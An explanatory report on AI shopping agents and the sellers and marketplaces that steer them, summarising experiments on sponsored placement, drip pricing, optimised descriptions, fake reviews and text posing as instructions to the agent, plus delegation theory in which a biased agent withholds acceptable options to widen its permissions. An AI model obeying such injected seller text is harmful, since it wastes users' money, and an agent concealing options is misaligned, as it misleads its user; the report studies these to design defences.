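# Designing AI buying agents that resist sellers who optimise against them

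## The user, the buying agent and the sellers

An AI buying agent searches for products, compares them and pays for one on a person's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, defines AI agents in general as autonomous systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". Designing a buying agent is hard because most of what it can learn about a product comes from the seller. Sellers want the agent to pick their products, and they can study how it picks and rewrite their listings accordingly. Work on the problem draws on the economics of delegation and disclosure, game theory and, more recently, tests of AI shopping agents.

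A user might tell a buying agent to buy a good laptop for under $1,000, mainly for writing and for long train journeys. The agent searches a marketplace, a platform that lists sellers' products and decides their order and presentation, and gets back several hundred listings. Each has a title, a price, a page of description and a star rating, and a few also have a certificate or a battery test. The agent can't inspect the laptops itself, so it has to choose from what it reads.

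### Buying agents in late 2026

The most used agent of this kind is probably Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse reads its user's email, books travel, negotiates, and pays with the user's card. A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through, and asks the user before anything consequential. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in November with a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

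Few people let buying agents complete a purchase. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, agents accounted for less than 1% of transactions, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026), even though Adobe counted 91% more AI-generated traffic to US retail sites than a year earlier. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents over those days. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares that with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025, which puts the agents' share at about 0.05%.

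Growth from this tiny base has been steep. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in the last full week of November. The size of these orders is less clear. Forter's average was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. But a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), puts agents at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions by number and only 0.2% by value, which would make their orders about half the size of the average one. Forter's merchants may be unusual, and I would not rely on either source for order size.

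Some shoppers and retailers are reluctant to let AI complete purchases. Wahba cites a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but 23% trusted it to handle transactions. In a test of 200 websites that 凤凰网 describes, about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not allow an AI assistant to complete a purchase. Amazon has blocked Muse from its store.

But the design of these systems matters more than the low share of completed purchases suggests. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's holiday shopping, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026). An assistant that only recommends a laptop reads the same listings as one that buys it, and a seller gains from misleading either.

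Sellers have started to adapt to buying agents, which Angelo (2026) describes as "a new type of shopper to court" for brands in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*. Agents respond less than people do to adverts made for human eyes, according to Marketplace's radio report *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), so a seller has reason to shift its effort to what agents do respond to. Forter advises shops to make their product data, prices and stock easy for software to parse, because "agents pick products from what they can read". This advice is harmless and honest sellers should take it, but a dishonest seller can also exploit agents' reliance on what they can read.

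### Two layers of delegation

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. These terms are much older than AI. In a house sale, for example, the seller is the principal and the estate agent is the agent. Trouble arises when the agent knows things the principal does not, or wants something different.

In the laptop purchase, delegation happens twice. The user first delegates the choice to the buying agent. This can go wrong even when the agent tries to serve the user, and Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons. The user cannot fully state what they want, and the agent can misread what they did state. In their example, someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one cares about dozens of things, so the buyer's wishes are much harder to pass on. Buying a laptop falls somewhere between the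 two, and here the user mentioned price and train journeys but not the keyboard.

The buying agent in turn relies on sellers and marketplaces to propose and describe products. It cannot buy a laptop that nobody has listed, and it will not learn that a hinge is weak unless somebody writes so where the agent can find it. Neither sellers nor marketplaces are expected to be loyal to the user. Each seller wants to sell its own laptop, whatever the user needs, and the marketplace considers its own revenue when it ranks listings. Product information originates on the sellers' side whether the agent orders through a shop's ordinary web pages, which it reads and clicks much as a person would, or through a commerce protocol, a standard channel in which the shop hands its checkout directly to the agent. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday went through web pages and 20%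 through a commerce protocol.

A gap in the first layer also widens the gap in the second. If the user asks only for "a good laptop", a seller is largely free to suggest what "good" means. If the user asks for at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a weight below 1.5 kilograms, the seller has to meet those figures or lie about them.

The rest of this report assumes that the buying agent is loyal, meaning that its goals are exactly the user's and it chooses badly only when it has a false belief about a product. This is a simplification, and the business models of 2026 make it harder to defend. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher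 warn that if dominant retail platforms control the leading agents, those agents may favour the platforms' interests, and that a biased algorithm may be harder to detect than a biased salesperson. An agent with its own interests needs limits on what it may buy. Assuming loyalty is still useful because it isolates the problem of false beliefs about products. Shahidi and colleagues expect users to want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents", but even a perfectly faithful agent buys the wrong laptop if it believes a false battery figure.

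### Beliefs, responses and commitment

A handful of terms from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, make the rest easier to state.

Suppose that 30% of laptops at this price run for ten hours or more on one charge. The agent's prior belief, before it reads a listing, is then 30% that the laptop is one of them. Suppose also that sellers write "all-day battery" for 90% of the long-running laptops and 30% of the others. Out of 100 listings, 27 long-running laptops carry the phrase (90% of 30) and so do 21 of the others (30% of 70). When the agent reads the phrase, its belief rises from 30% to a posterior belief, meaning its belief after taking the evidence into account, of 27 out of 48, or about 56%.

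A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other parties do. If the agent ranks listings with the phrase higher, the best response of a seller whose laptop lasts six hours is to add the phrase, since doing so is free. Soon all 100 listings have it, 30 for long-running laptops and 70 for others, so the posterior falls back to 30%, where the agent started.

In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its action alone. In one equilibrium here, every seller writes "all-day battery" and the agent ignores the phrase. A seller would gain nothing by deleting it, and the agent would learn nothing by trusting it again. Signals that cost money to send, or that sellers cannot fake, can lead to quite different equilibria.

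Commitment means fixing the agent's rule in advance and keeping to it even when another choice looks better afterwards. For example, an agent might have a rule against buying any laptop without a battery test from an outside laboratory. If the best listing by every other measure has no such test, making an exception may be the best choice for that one purchase. But if the agent makes exceptions, sellers have less reason to get their laptops tested, which makes its later purchases worse, so a committed agent passes the listing over. Commitment may be easier for software than for people, since a developer can write the rule into the program. It only influences sellers if they know about the rule or can work it out from which listings win.

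### Four kinds of seller signal

Seller-controlled evidence is any product signal whose content a seller can choose or alter. It has four kinds, based on what the seller can do. Independent evidence, in the last row of the table, is a signal the seller cannot alter.

| Signal | What the seller decides | Laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable evidence | Whether to show it | A laboratory's signed battery report, which the seller ordered and is free to keep back |
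| Unverifiable claim | Everything about it, at no cost | "Whisper-quiet and perfect for students" |
| Test the seller designs | What to measure, and under what conditions | An 18-hour battery figure, true for video playback with a dim screen and the wireless off |
| Inflatable data | How far to push it up, at some cost | A 4.8-star rating that the seller has raised with refunds for good reviews |
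| Independent evidence | Nothing | A battery test by a consumer magazine that bought its own laptop |

Two laboratory reports that look the same can be different kinds of evidence, depending on who ordered them. If the seller ordered the report, the agent has to consider that there may be others it hasn't seen, because a seller would withhold a bad result. A bad result from a magazine's independent test would reach the agent as easily as a good one.

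The 18-hour battery figure is a stranger case because it is true. The seller chose the test conditions and then accurately reported the result, whatever it was. But a train passenger with the screen at full brightness will run out of power well before 18 hours. An agent that checks only for lies will miss this, because the seller influences the buyer only through the choice of test.

Unlike an unverifiable claim, inflatable data takes money or effort to push up. Sellers have to buy reviews or work to get them. Matching a listing's title to users' search terms is easier, but it still takes some work and can make the title ugly. Because of these drawbacks, sellers do not all inflate their data equally, and a high rating may still be somewhat related to a laptop's quality.

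Which kind a claim belongs to depends on what the agent can check. An agent that sees only the listing cannot verify "16 gigabytes of memory", but an agent with a trustworthy database of model numbers can look the figure up. Better tools therefore reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it. A magazine tests only a small part of what is on sale, so an agent comparing several hundred laptops will have little or no independent evidence about most of them.

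### Why seller optimisation is not random error

Every buyer works with imperfect information, and statistics has a standard treatment for it. Suppose true battery life varies across laptops with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two hours, and that an honest but sloppy test adds a random error with a standard deviation of one hour. The best estimate then moves from the average towards the measured figure by a fraction

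$$w = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8.$$

When a laptop measures three hours above average, the agent estimates that it is 2.4 hours above average. The agent keeps only a fraction of the measured difference, here 0.8, and the fraction is smaller when the measurement is noisier. On average, no other fixed fraction gives a more accurate estimate. Taking more measurements also helps, because random errors fall on both sides of the true value and tend to cancel.

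This works because the errors do not depend on $w$. The sloppy test is equally sloppy whether the agent gives its result a weight of 0.8 or zero. If the sellers supply the battery figure instead, the size of the error does depend on the weight. A seller has no reason to inflate the figure to influence this agent if the agent gives it no weight, but at a weight of 0.8 each extra claimed hour raises the laptop's score by 0.8 hours, so sellers will claim extra hours. An agent that estimated its weight from last year's listings would be using data from sellers who faced a different rule, and sellers would begin to change their claims as soon as it applied the new weight.

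The errors also all point the same way, so collecting more data does not help. A thousand bought reviews mislead at least as much as ten. A uniform upward error would do little damage by itself, because the laptops would stay in the same order if every seller added exactly two hours to its claimed battery life. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability, which is how far a seller inflates its data in response to a given incentive. A seller that adds four hours can overtake a better laptop whose seller cautiously adds half an hour.

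Shahidi and colleagues expect that incentives to exploit agents' decision rules will grow as agents matter more to markets. They compare this to "black-hat" optimisation, in which people tailor web pages to deceive a ranking system. A language model that reads listings is vulnerable to more than false figures. In tests, such agents have changed their choice when only the presentation changed.

The agent can discount seller-controlled evidence, giving it reduced weight as in the calculation above, or ignore it, giving it zero weight. If the agent ignores the evidence, nothing a seller does to it can change the choice. Any weight above zero gives sellers a reason to distort it. The usual statistical argument for discounting is that an inflated rating may still carry some information about the laptop, but this assumes that the evidence stays the same however the agent reads it. For each kind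 of signal, the agent needs to know whether what it learns by discounting justifies the distortion that results.

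## How sellers and marketplaces move an agent's choice

Steering means changing what an agent sees, or how it is presented, so that the agent chooses differently even though the products are the same. Sellers do this by rewriting their listings, and marketplaces do it by deciding which listings come first, which carry a badge and when the full price appears. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much steering changes AI agents' choices, mostly in simulated shops where the researchers know which product the agent should buy.

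### Steering without a single lie

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine such marketplaces, with goods ranging from groceries and sneakers to holiday lodging. In each task, a user sets requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and names qualities to maximise or minimise, such as battery life and weight. Exactly one of the catalogue's roughly 70 products meets every requirement and beats all the other qualifying products on every named quality. The agent succeeds only if it buys that product.

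Every task runs in two versions of the marketplace. The matched control shows plain listings, while the other version uses eight steering mechanisms to favour six products, which the researchers picked at random from everything except the best one. The steering involves no false statements, such as fake reviews or invented former prices, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays. The products, prices and specifications are identical in both versions, so any difference in what agents buy comes from presentation.

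Across five models from different developers, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of runs with steering. Steering shifted their purchases to the six favoured products, which they bought in 1.3% of control runs and 62.8% of steered runs. When steered agents missed the best product, their purchases averaged about 0.11 on a scale where 1 is the best product and 0 is one that barely meets the requirements or fails them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the five, bought the best product in only 53.8% of steered runs, down from 91.0%.

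Li and colleagues then switched on one mechanism at a time in their general-retail marketplace, using GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts). Each row below covers 60 runs.

| Mechanism switched on | What the marketplace does | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lists products plainly | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
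| Preferential ranking | Lists favoured products first by default | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Shows a base price in the results and the full price only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects add-ons and upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Friction | Adds steps to reaching other products or undoing a default | 95.0% |
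| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays existing ratings more prominently | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Adds accurate low-stock and popularity notices | 98.3% |
| All eight | Does all of the above | 51.7% |

The last few mechanisms in the table, each tested alone, caused losses of only one to three purchases out of 60, too few to rank them against each other. The top of the table clearly shows that what the agent sees first matters far more than badges or urgency. The separate losses add up to 105 percentage points, but all eight mechanisms together caused a loss of only 48.3, so they must largely exploit the same weaknesses.

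### A place at the top, and the label on it

Sponsored placement combines a prominent position with a label disclosing that the placement was paid for. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured the effects of the two separately in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (posted August 2025, revised October 2025). Their simulator, ACES, shows an agent a page of eight listings adapted from Amazon, in two rows of four. It shuffles the positions, assigns tags at random and varies prices, ratings and review counts to isolate the effect of each on the agent's choice.

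They summarised the choices of each model with a standard formula. Listing $i$ has a score $U_i$, the sum of contributions from its position, tags, price, rating and so on, and the agent picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

Adding $b$ to a listing's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by $e^b$. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the marketplace adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. This raises a listing's chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24%. The same badge raises it to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

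A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, though only about a 17% increase for Gemini. A seller who pays for a top slot therefore gains far more from the position than they lose from the label, which explains how sponsored placement can be the most damaging mechanism in CAVEAT.

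The best position for a product depends on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand half of the page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, but this had little effect. The position effects also persisted when they replaced the page with a plain text list of product data, much like what a commerce protocol delivers.

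Badges seem to influence agents much more in ACES than in CAVEAT, where trust signals alone harmed only two purchases in 60. The models differ, but the difference in users' requests is the likelier reason. CAVEAT's users name measurable qualities, whereas under the standard ACES instruction the user has no particular requirements, so the agent can treat a badge as a reason to buy. When Allouah and colleagues added an instruction to prioritise price, the badge had much less effect.

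A third experiment supports the same conclusion. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, as Nordqvist (2026) describes in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*. The models chose the lowest unit price less often when they had a vague instruction and faced an artificial cost for inspecting product details. A marketplace can make details harder to inspect by moving them a few clicks away. In CAVEAT, where the requests were precise, extra steps alone did little harm.

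### Where the decision fails

Li and colleagues read 200 runs to find out why agents bought the wrong product. They saw three recurring failures and then designed a controlled test for each.

The most damaging failure was *premature search closure*, in which the agent compares a few acceptable products and stops looking. The researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. In its normal place, agents had opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Visibility alone can't explain such a large increase, since agents had already looked at the product in most runs and turned it down. Stopping early is sensible when the first results are a fair sample of what is on sale, but here the marketplace had chosen which products appeared first.

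Agents are more likely to settle for an adequate product when the catalogue is bigger. Li and colleagues built five tasks with 2,112 products each, spread over 88 pages of results, and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. It bought the best product in 90% of control runs. When steering filled the first page with favoured products, it failed in all 50 runs. Each time it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The best product wasn't on the first page in the control runs either, so the agent was able to look further or use the site's filters.

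More reasoning helps in the small catalogue. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high effort lifted its rate under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and gained nothing more at high. But at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero in the large catalogue. Extra reasoning seems to improve how the agent compares products it has already found more than it extends the search. Li and colleagues built a checking procedure, CAVEAT-Harness, that recovers much of that loss.

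*Objective drift* is an agent's failure to stick to what the user asked for. Users in the test named two preferences without ranking them, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, and the researchers reversed the order. Among the products they had inspected, agents bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The test involved no sellers, but an agent that infers a priority from word order may also infer one from what a listing emphasises.

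Agents also showed *premature commitment*, treating a fact as settled before they had checked it. In 23 runs the agent found the best product but rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price it would pay. Delaying a price is enough to trigger this. With only drip pricing switched on, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 runs.

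None of these failures comes from believing a false claim, so a rule for how much to trust sellers would not fix them by itself. An agent could ignore a seller's description entirely and still choose which laptops to compare based on paid placement.

### What a seller's words are worth

A seller usually can't set its product's rank, but it does write the description. Allouah and colleagues tested how much rewriting a description changes an agent's choices. They recorded how often an agent bought each of eight products over 200 trials, then picked one product at random from those with some sales. They gave a second AI model the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. Then they reran the 200 trials with the new description.

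One rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, but some of the other gains were far above average, such as 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini and 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT-4.1. A seller who tries several versions on several products should expect to get some of these large gains. *Toolflation* (2026) studies a similar effect in a market for software tools, where AI buyers see only a random code name and a description for each tool, and AI sellers can compete only through the description. It finds that the sellers spontaneously optimise their text for the buyers, which distorts the market.

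In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure in money how strongly a single sentence sways an agent's choice, which market share doesn't reveal. They show an agent two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, add one sentence to one of them, and raise that product's price until the agent picks it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price equivalent. Their 113,472 trials cover seven models, with the fullest results for GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. The figures below are for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

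| Sentence added to the listing | Price equivalent |
|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it," against a rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." | 22.3% |

The 10,000-customer sentence offsets a price increase of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with that sentence essentially every time, but it did the same for a product with a neutral extra sentence. When two products are otherwise the same, almost any small difference decides the choice, so counting choices at equal prices makes harmless sentences look influential. Raising the price of the product with the added sentence shows which sentences would make the user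 pay significantly more.

Most of these sentences are unverifiable claims, but giving them weight isn't necessarily irrational. The claim about 10,000 customers, if true, gives the agent some information, and Buecheler and colleagues note that a price equivalent does not prove a bias. The result in the last row is harder to defend, because both headphones have the same return rate, yet GPT-4o would accept a price more than a fifth higher for the version that mentions customers keeping them.

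Relevance did have some effect on GPT-4o. A recommendation from "audio experts" on a coffee machine was worth only 1.9%, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. Other models had different weaknesses. For Claude Sonnet, the 10,000-customer sentence was worth 1.8% and the experts 1.6%, but these low figures partly reflect its strong sensitivity to price. At equal prices, it too favoured the product that experts recommended. Amazon's small Nova Micro model barely reacts to price and kept choosing the "best-selling" product at more than double the price of its rival.

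### Lies, fake deals and fake shops

The steering described so far uses claims that are true or at least plausible. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines open deception. In its simulation, customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. The study tested five kinds of manipulation in the businesses' descriptions: invented awards, made-up reviews, scare stories about rivals, and mild and strong versions of text that poses as instructions to the agent. It also included an honest control.

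The strongest models mostly resisted manipulation. It had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted it well, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strong version of the fake instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and fake instructions often redirected all of their payments to the manipulator.

Models from 2025 could resist open lies, but stronger models from 2026 failed in CAVEAT, where nobody lies. The two tests test different things. A restaurant that boasts of an unlikely award, or claims that its neighbours poison their customers, gives the agent a reason to be suspicious. In CAVEAT, an agent could check every statement on the first page, correctly find them all true, and still buy the wrong laptop because the best one was on page 40.

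Bansal and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the models that resisted lies were badly affected by the order in which proposals arrived. Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, so a business would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

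Agents that resist crude lies in a simulation may still miss other fakes. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine AI models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips that included what he calls an obviously fake deal. The models bought it 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The choice of model may therefore matter more to a user than any average across AI agents.

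Live chatbots also recommend fake shops. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the firm Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Risky sites, which impersonated real retailers, revived dead ones or sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of answers from Perplexity, 8% from ChatGPT and 4% from Gemini. Of those answers, 57% recommended the risky site as a place to shop and only 9% warned the user against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands, perhaps because the web holds less genuine information about them. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, scammers are now using AI to create fake shops.

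### When the marketplace and the sellers both learn

In all of these tests, people designed the steering by hand. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a marketplace and six sellers that learn to steer agents by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The marketplace chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, and it also places badges and decoys. Each seller chooses how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tune its description. The marketplace and the sellers never communicate with each other.

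Harm here is measured by the loss of consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When only the marketplace learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0% compared with an honest market. When only the sellers learned and the marketplace ranked by quality, it rose by 9.6%. When both learned together, it fell by 37.1%, more than the 17.4% fall that adding the two effects would give. The marketplace was selling the best positions to the highest bidders, and a tuned description works best in a prominent position.

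The gain from sellers acting alone depends on the simulation's assumption that better products earn more per sale. Their sellers therefore have more reason to tune their descriptions, so the most heavily tuned listings tend to be the good ones. If the worst products earned the most per sale, as may well happen with knockoffs, the same learning could hurt consumers.

The large harm also depends heavily on how Affonso modelled the agent, which is a formula rather than a live language model, with biases set from earlier studies, including ACES. In that formula, quality and price separate the best of the six products from the worst by only about 0.05 points, while first place in the ranking adds 1.30, which explains why position bias alone produced most of the harm. The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested were less extreme. A place in the top row affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices about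 as much as halving the price, a strong bias but one that a much better offer can overcome. The interaction between ranking and tuning is plausible, but the 37.1% figure is not a forecast.

### From simulated shops to real ones

CAVEAT measures what happens when the marketplace's interests conflict with the user's, but not how often they do. It selects the marketplace's favoured products at random. On a real platform, a seller might pay for the top slot to launch an excellent laptop or to sell one that nobody would otherwise buy, and the harm from sponsored placement depends on which is more common. CAVEAT also uses invented brands, whereas a real agent may already have information about a brand, such as that its hinges break, or may look for a review on another site.

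Other simplifications make the tests too easy. Li and colleagues left out every deceptive practice, and the mechanisms they tested stay fixed while the agent shops. A real marketplace can try thousands of layouts on the agents that visit it and keep the layouts that sell. ACES and the price-equivalent tests are simpler still, since the agent chooses from a single page without having to search.

Newer models may well resist steering better, at least in small catalogues. At low reasoning effort in CAVEAT's retail marketplace, GPT-5 never chose the best product under steering, while GPT-5.5 chose it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study, 51.7%. The closest thing to a test of current products is a Visa experiment reported in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). Shopping agents failed at nearly half of their tasks, with Gemini and Muse scoring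 highest. But the experiment tested whether agents could complete a task such as buying a television, so an agent that bought the wrong television for its user could still pass.

Trials with real goods and real money are rare. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents acting for the company's employees made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The sellers were colleagues selling their own belongings, and they had far less reason to study how a buying agent chooses than a business that sells to thousands of such agents.

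## Limiting what may be bought and how options are found

Sellers can only steer an agent among the purchases it is allowed to make. If the user forbids it to spend more than $1,000, it won't buy a $1,400 laptop, however the seller arranges the page. Economists study such limits as delegation without payments, where the principal cannot reward the agent for choosing well and can only decide in advance which choices to allow. The theory covers both the user's delegation to the buying agent and the buying agent's delegation to a marketplace. The user can limit what the agent buys, and the agent, which cannot pay the marketplace for an honest ranking, can limit which of the marketplace's proposals it accepts.

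### Spending caps

An agent's permission set is the set of purchases its user allows it to make without asking. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), traces the problem of choosing this set to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1978 thesis. In Holmström's model, only the agent knows the circumstances that determine which option is best, and it picks the permitted option it prefers. He worked out when the best permission set is a single interval, such as every price up to $1,000. He also showed that an agent should have more freedom the closer its preferences are to those of the principal (here, the user).

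Suppose the right price for a user's laptop is equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,500, and only the agent knows it, because it has seen what work the user does. Suppose also that the agent is biased towards spending $100 more than the right price, perhaps because it earns a commission, and that the harm from a wrong price grows with the square of the error. The best spending cap for the user is then $1,400. The agent spends the full $1,400 whenever the right price is above $1,300, and right prices in that range average $1,400, so moving the cap either way would increase the expected harm. If the bias is $300, the best cap falls to $1,200. If it is $500, the best cap is $1,000 and the agent always spends exactly that, so the user gets no benefit from what the agent knows.

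Melumad and Shibano first calculated permission sets under assumptions like these in 1991, according to the working paper of *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008). If the agent's ideal choice responds to circumstances more or less strongly than the principal's does, the best set may not be an interval. For example, it could allow cheap and expensive laptops but nothing in between.

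The argument that a loyal agent needs no cap relies on a strong assumption, that the agent's beliefs are sound. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that when a principal and agent share the same values, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if it would defer completely to the agent's expectations. Given the results on steering, few users should defer to a shopping agent that much. A cap also limits how much a loyal agent can lose when a seller fools it.

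### Why a good rule forbids some good purchases

In Armstrong and Vickers's (2010) model, each option has a value to the principal and a separate value to the agent. The agent has a random number of options, and only it knows what they are. The principal can verify the option the agent chooses but never sees the rejected ones. A user is in the same position, since they can examine the laptop that arrives but not the ones the agent passed over.

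Suppose sellers pay a buying agent by commission. A shop's own-brand laptop is always in stock, leaves the user $20 better off than buying nothing, and earns the agent $50. A better laptop leaves the user $100 better off and earns the agent $10, but it is in stock only with probability $q$. If the user permits both, the agent always buys the own-brand laptop and the user gains $20. If the user forbids the own-brand laptop, the average gain is $100q$ dollars, so forbidding it is better on average whenever the other laptop is in stock more than 20% of the time. However, when the better laptop is out of stock, the user gets nothing, even though the own-brand laptop was worth buying.

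Armstrong and Vickers show that this holds generally. If a rule permits every purchase that benefits the user at all, tightening it slightly excludes only purchases worth almost nothing to the user. Sometimes the agent then buys its next favourite among the permitted options instead, which is worth clearly more than nothing on average. So a little tightening always makes the user better off on average, as long as the agent sometimes has more than one option.

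The best rule sets a minimum value to the user, $r(u)$, that depends on the agent's own payoff $u$. Armstrong and Vickers solve a simple case exactly. The agent's payoff is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the user's benefit is spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, and the number of options follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with average $\mu$. The user gives no weight to the agent's income. The threshold then rises with $u$ at the rate

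$$r'(u) = \mu\,\frac{(1-r)^2}{4},$$

where $(1-r)^2/4$ is the average amount by which a random option clears the threshold, counting failures as zero. Starting from $r(0)=0$, the solution is

$$r(u) = \frac{\mu u}{4+\mu u}.$$

When the agent has four options on average, a laptop that pays it no commission only has to be better than no laptop. One that pays half the maximum commission must be worth at least 0.33 to the user, and one that pays the maximum must be worth at least 0.5. With 36 options on average, the minimum for a laptop that pays the maximum commission rises to 0.9. The user should be stricter when the agent has more options, because a large catalogue probably contains something that suits both the user and the agent. If the best laptops also tend to pay the highest commissions, the user can be more lenient.

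To apply this rule, the user has to know the commission. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse completes a sale. If users could see the fee for each product, they could set a higher minimum for the products that earn Meta the most. Otherwise, they can only set the same minimum for every product.

Required features are permission sets too. A requirement of "at least 16 gigabytes and under 1.5 kilograms" rules out a 1.55-kilogram laptop with an excellent battery that the user might have loved. That loss can be worth accepting if the agent earns commissions. If the agent is loyal and can check the specifications, it's usually better to state the weight as a preference and require only what the user can't do without.

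There are reasons to give more freedom to an agent with interests of its own. In Armstrong and Vickers's second model, searching takes effort from the agent, and the best rule may then permit some purchases that harm the principal, because the prospect of a high payoff keeps the agent looking. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* finds that a capable agent with somewhat different values can be worth more than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. For example, an assistant that takes commissions but can order from any shop may serve a user better than a loyal one that half the large retailers block.

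### Refusing exceptions

These limits work only if the user commits to them. Suppose the agent reports that it found nothing under $1,000 but could buy a very good laptop for $1,050. An agent that expects the user to approve such exceptions has less reason to search thoroughly below $1,000, or to report what it found there.

In the model in Wenhao Li's *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (2023), the principal announces a permission set each round, and the agent either picks an option from it or stays silent. Silence suggests that nothing permitted was available, so the principal is tempted to widen the set. A sufficiently patient agent exploits this by staying silent about acceptable options until its favourite is permitted. If the principal can't commit to future limits, the only equilibrium outcome is that it permits everything at the start and the agent takes its favourite.

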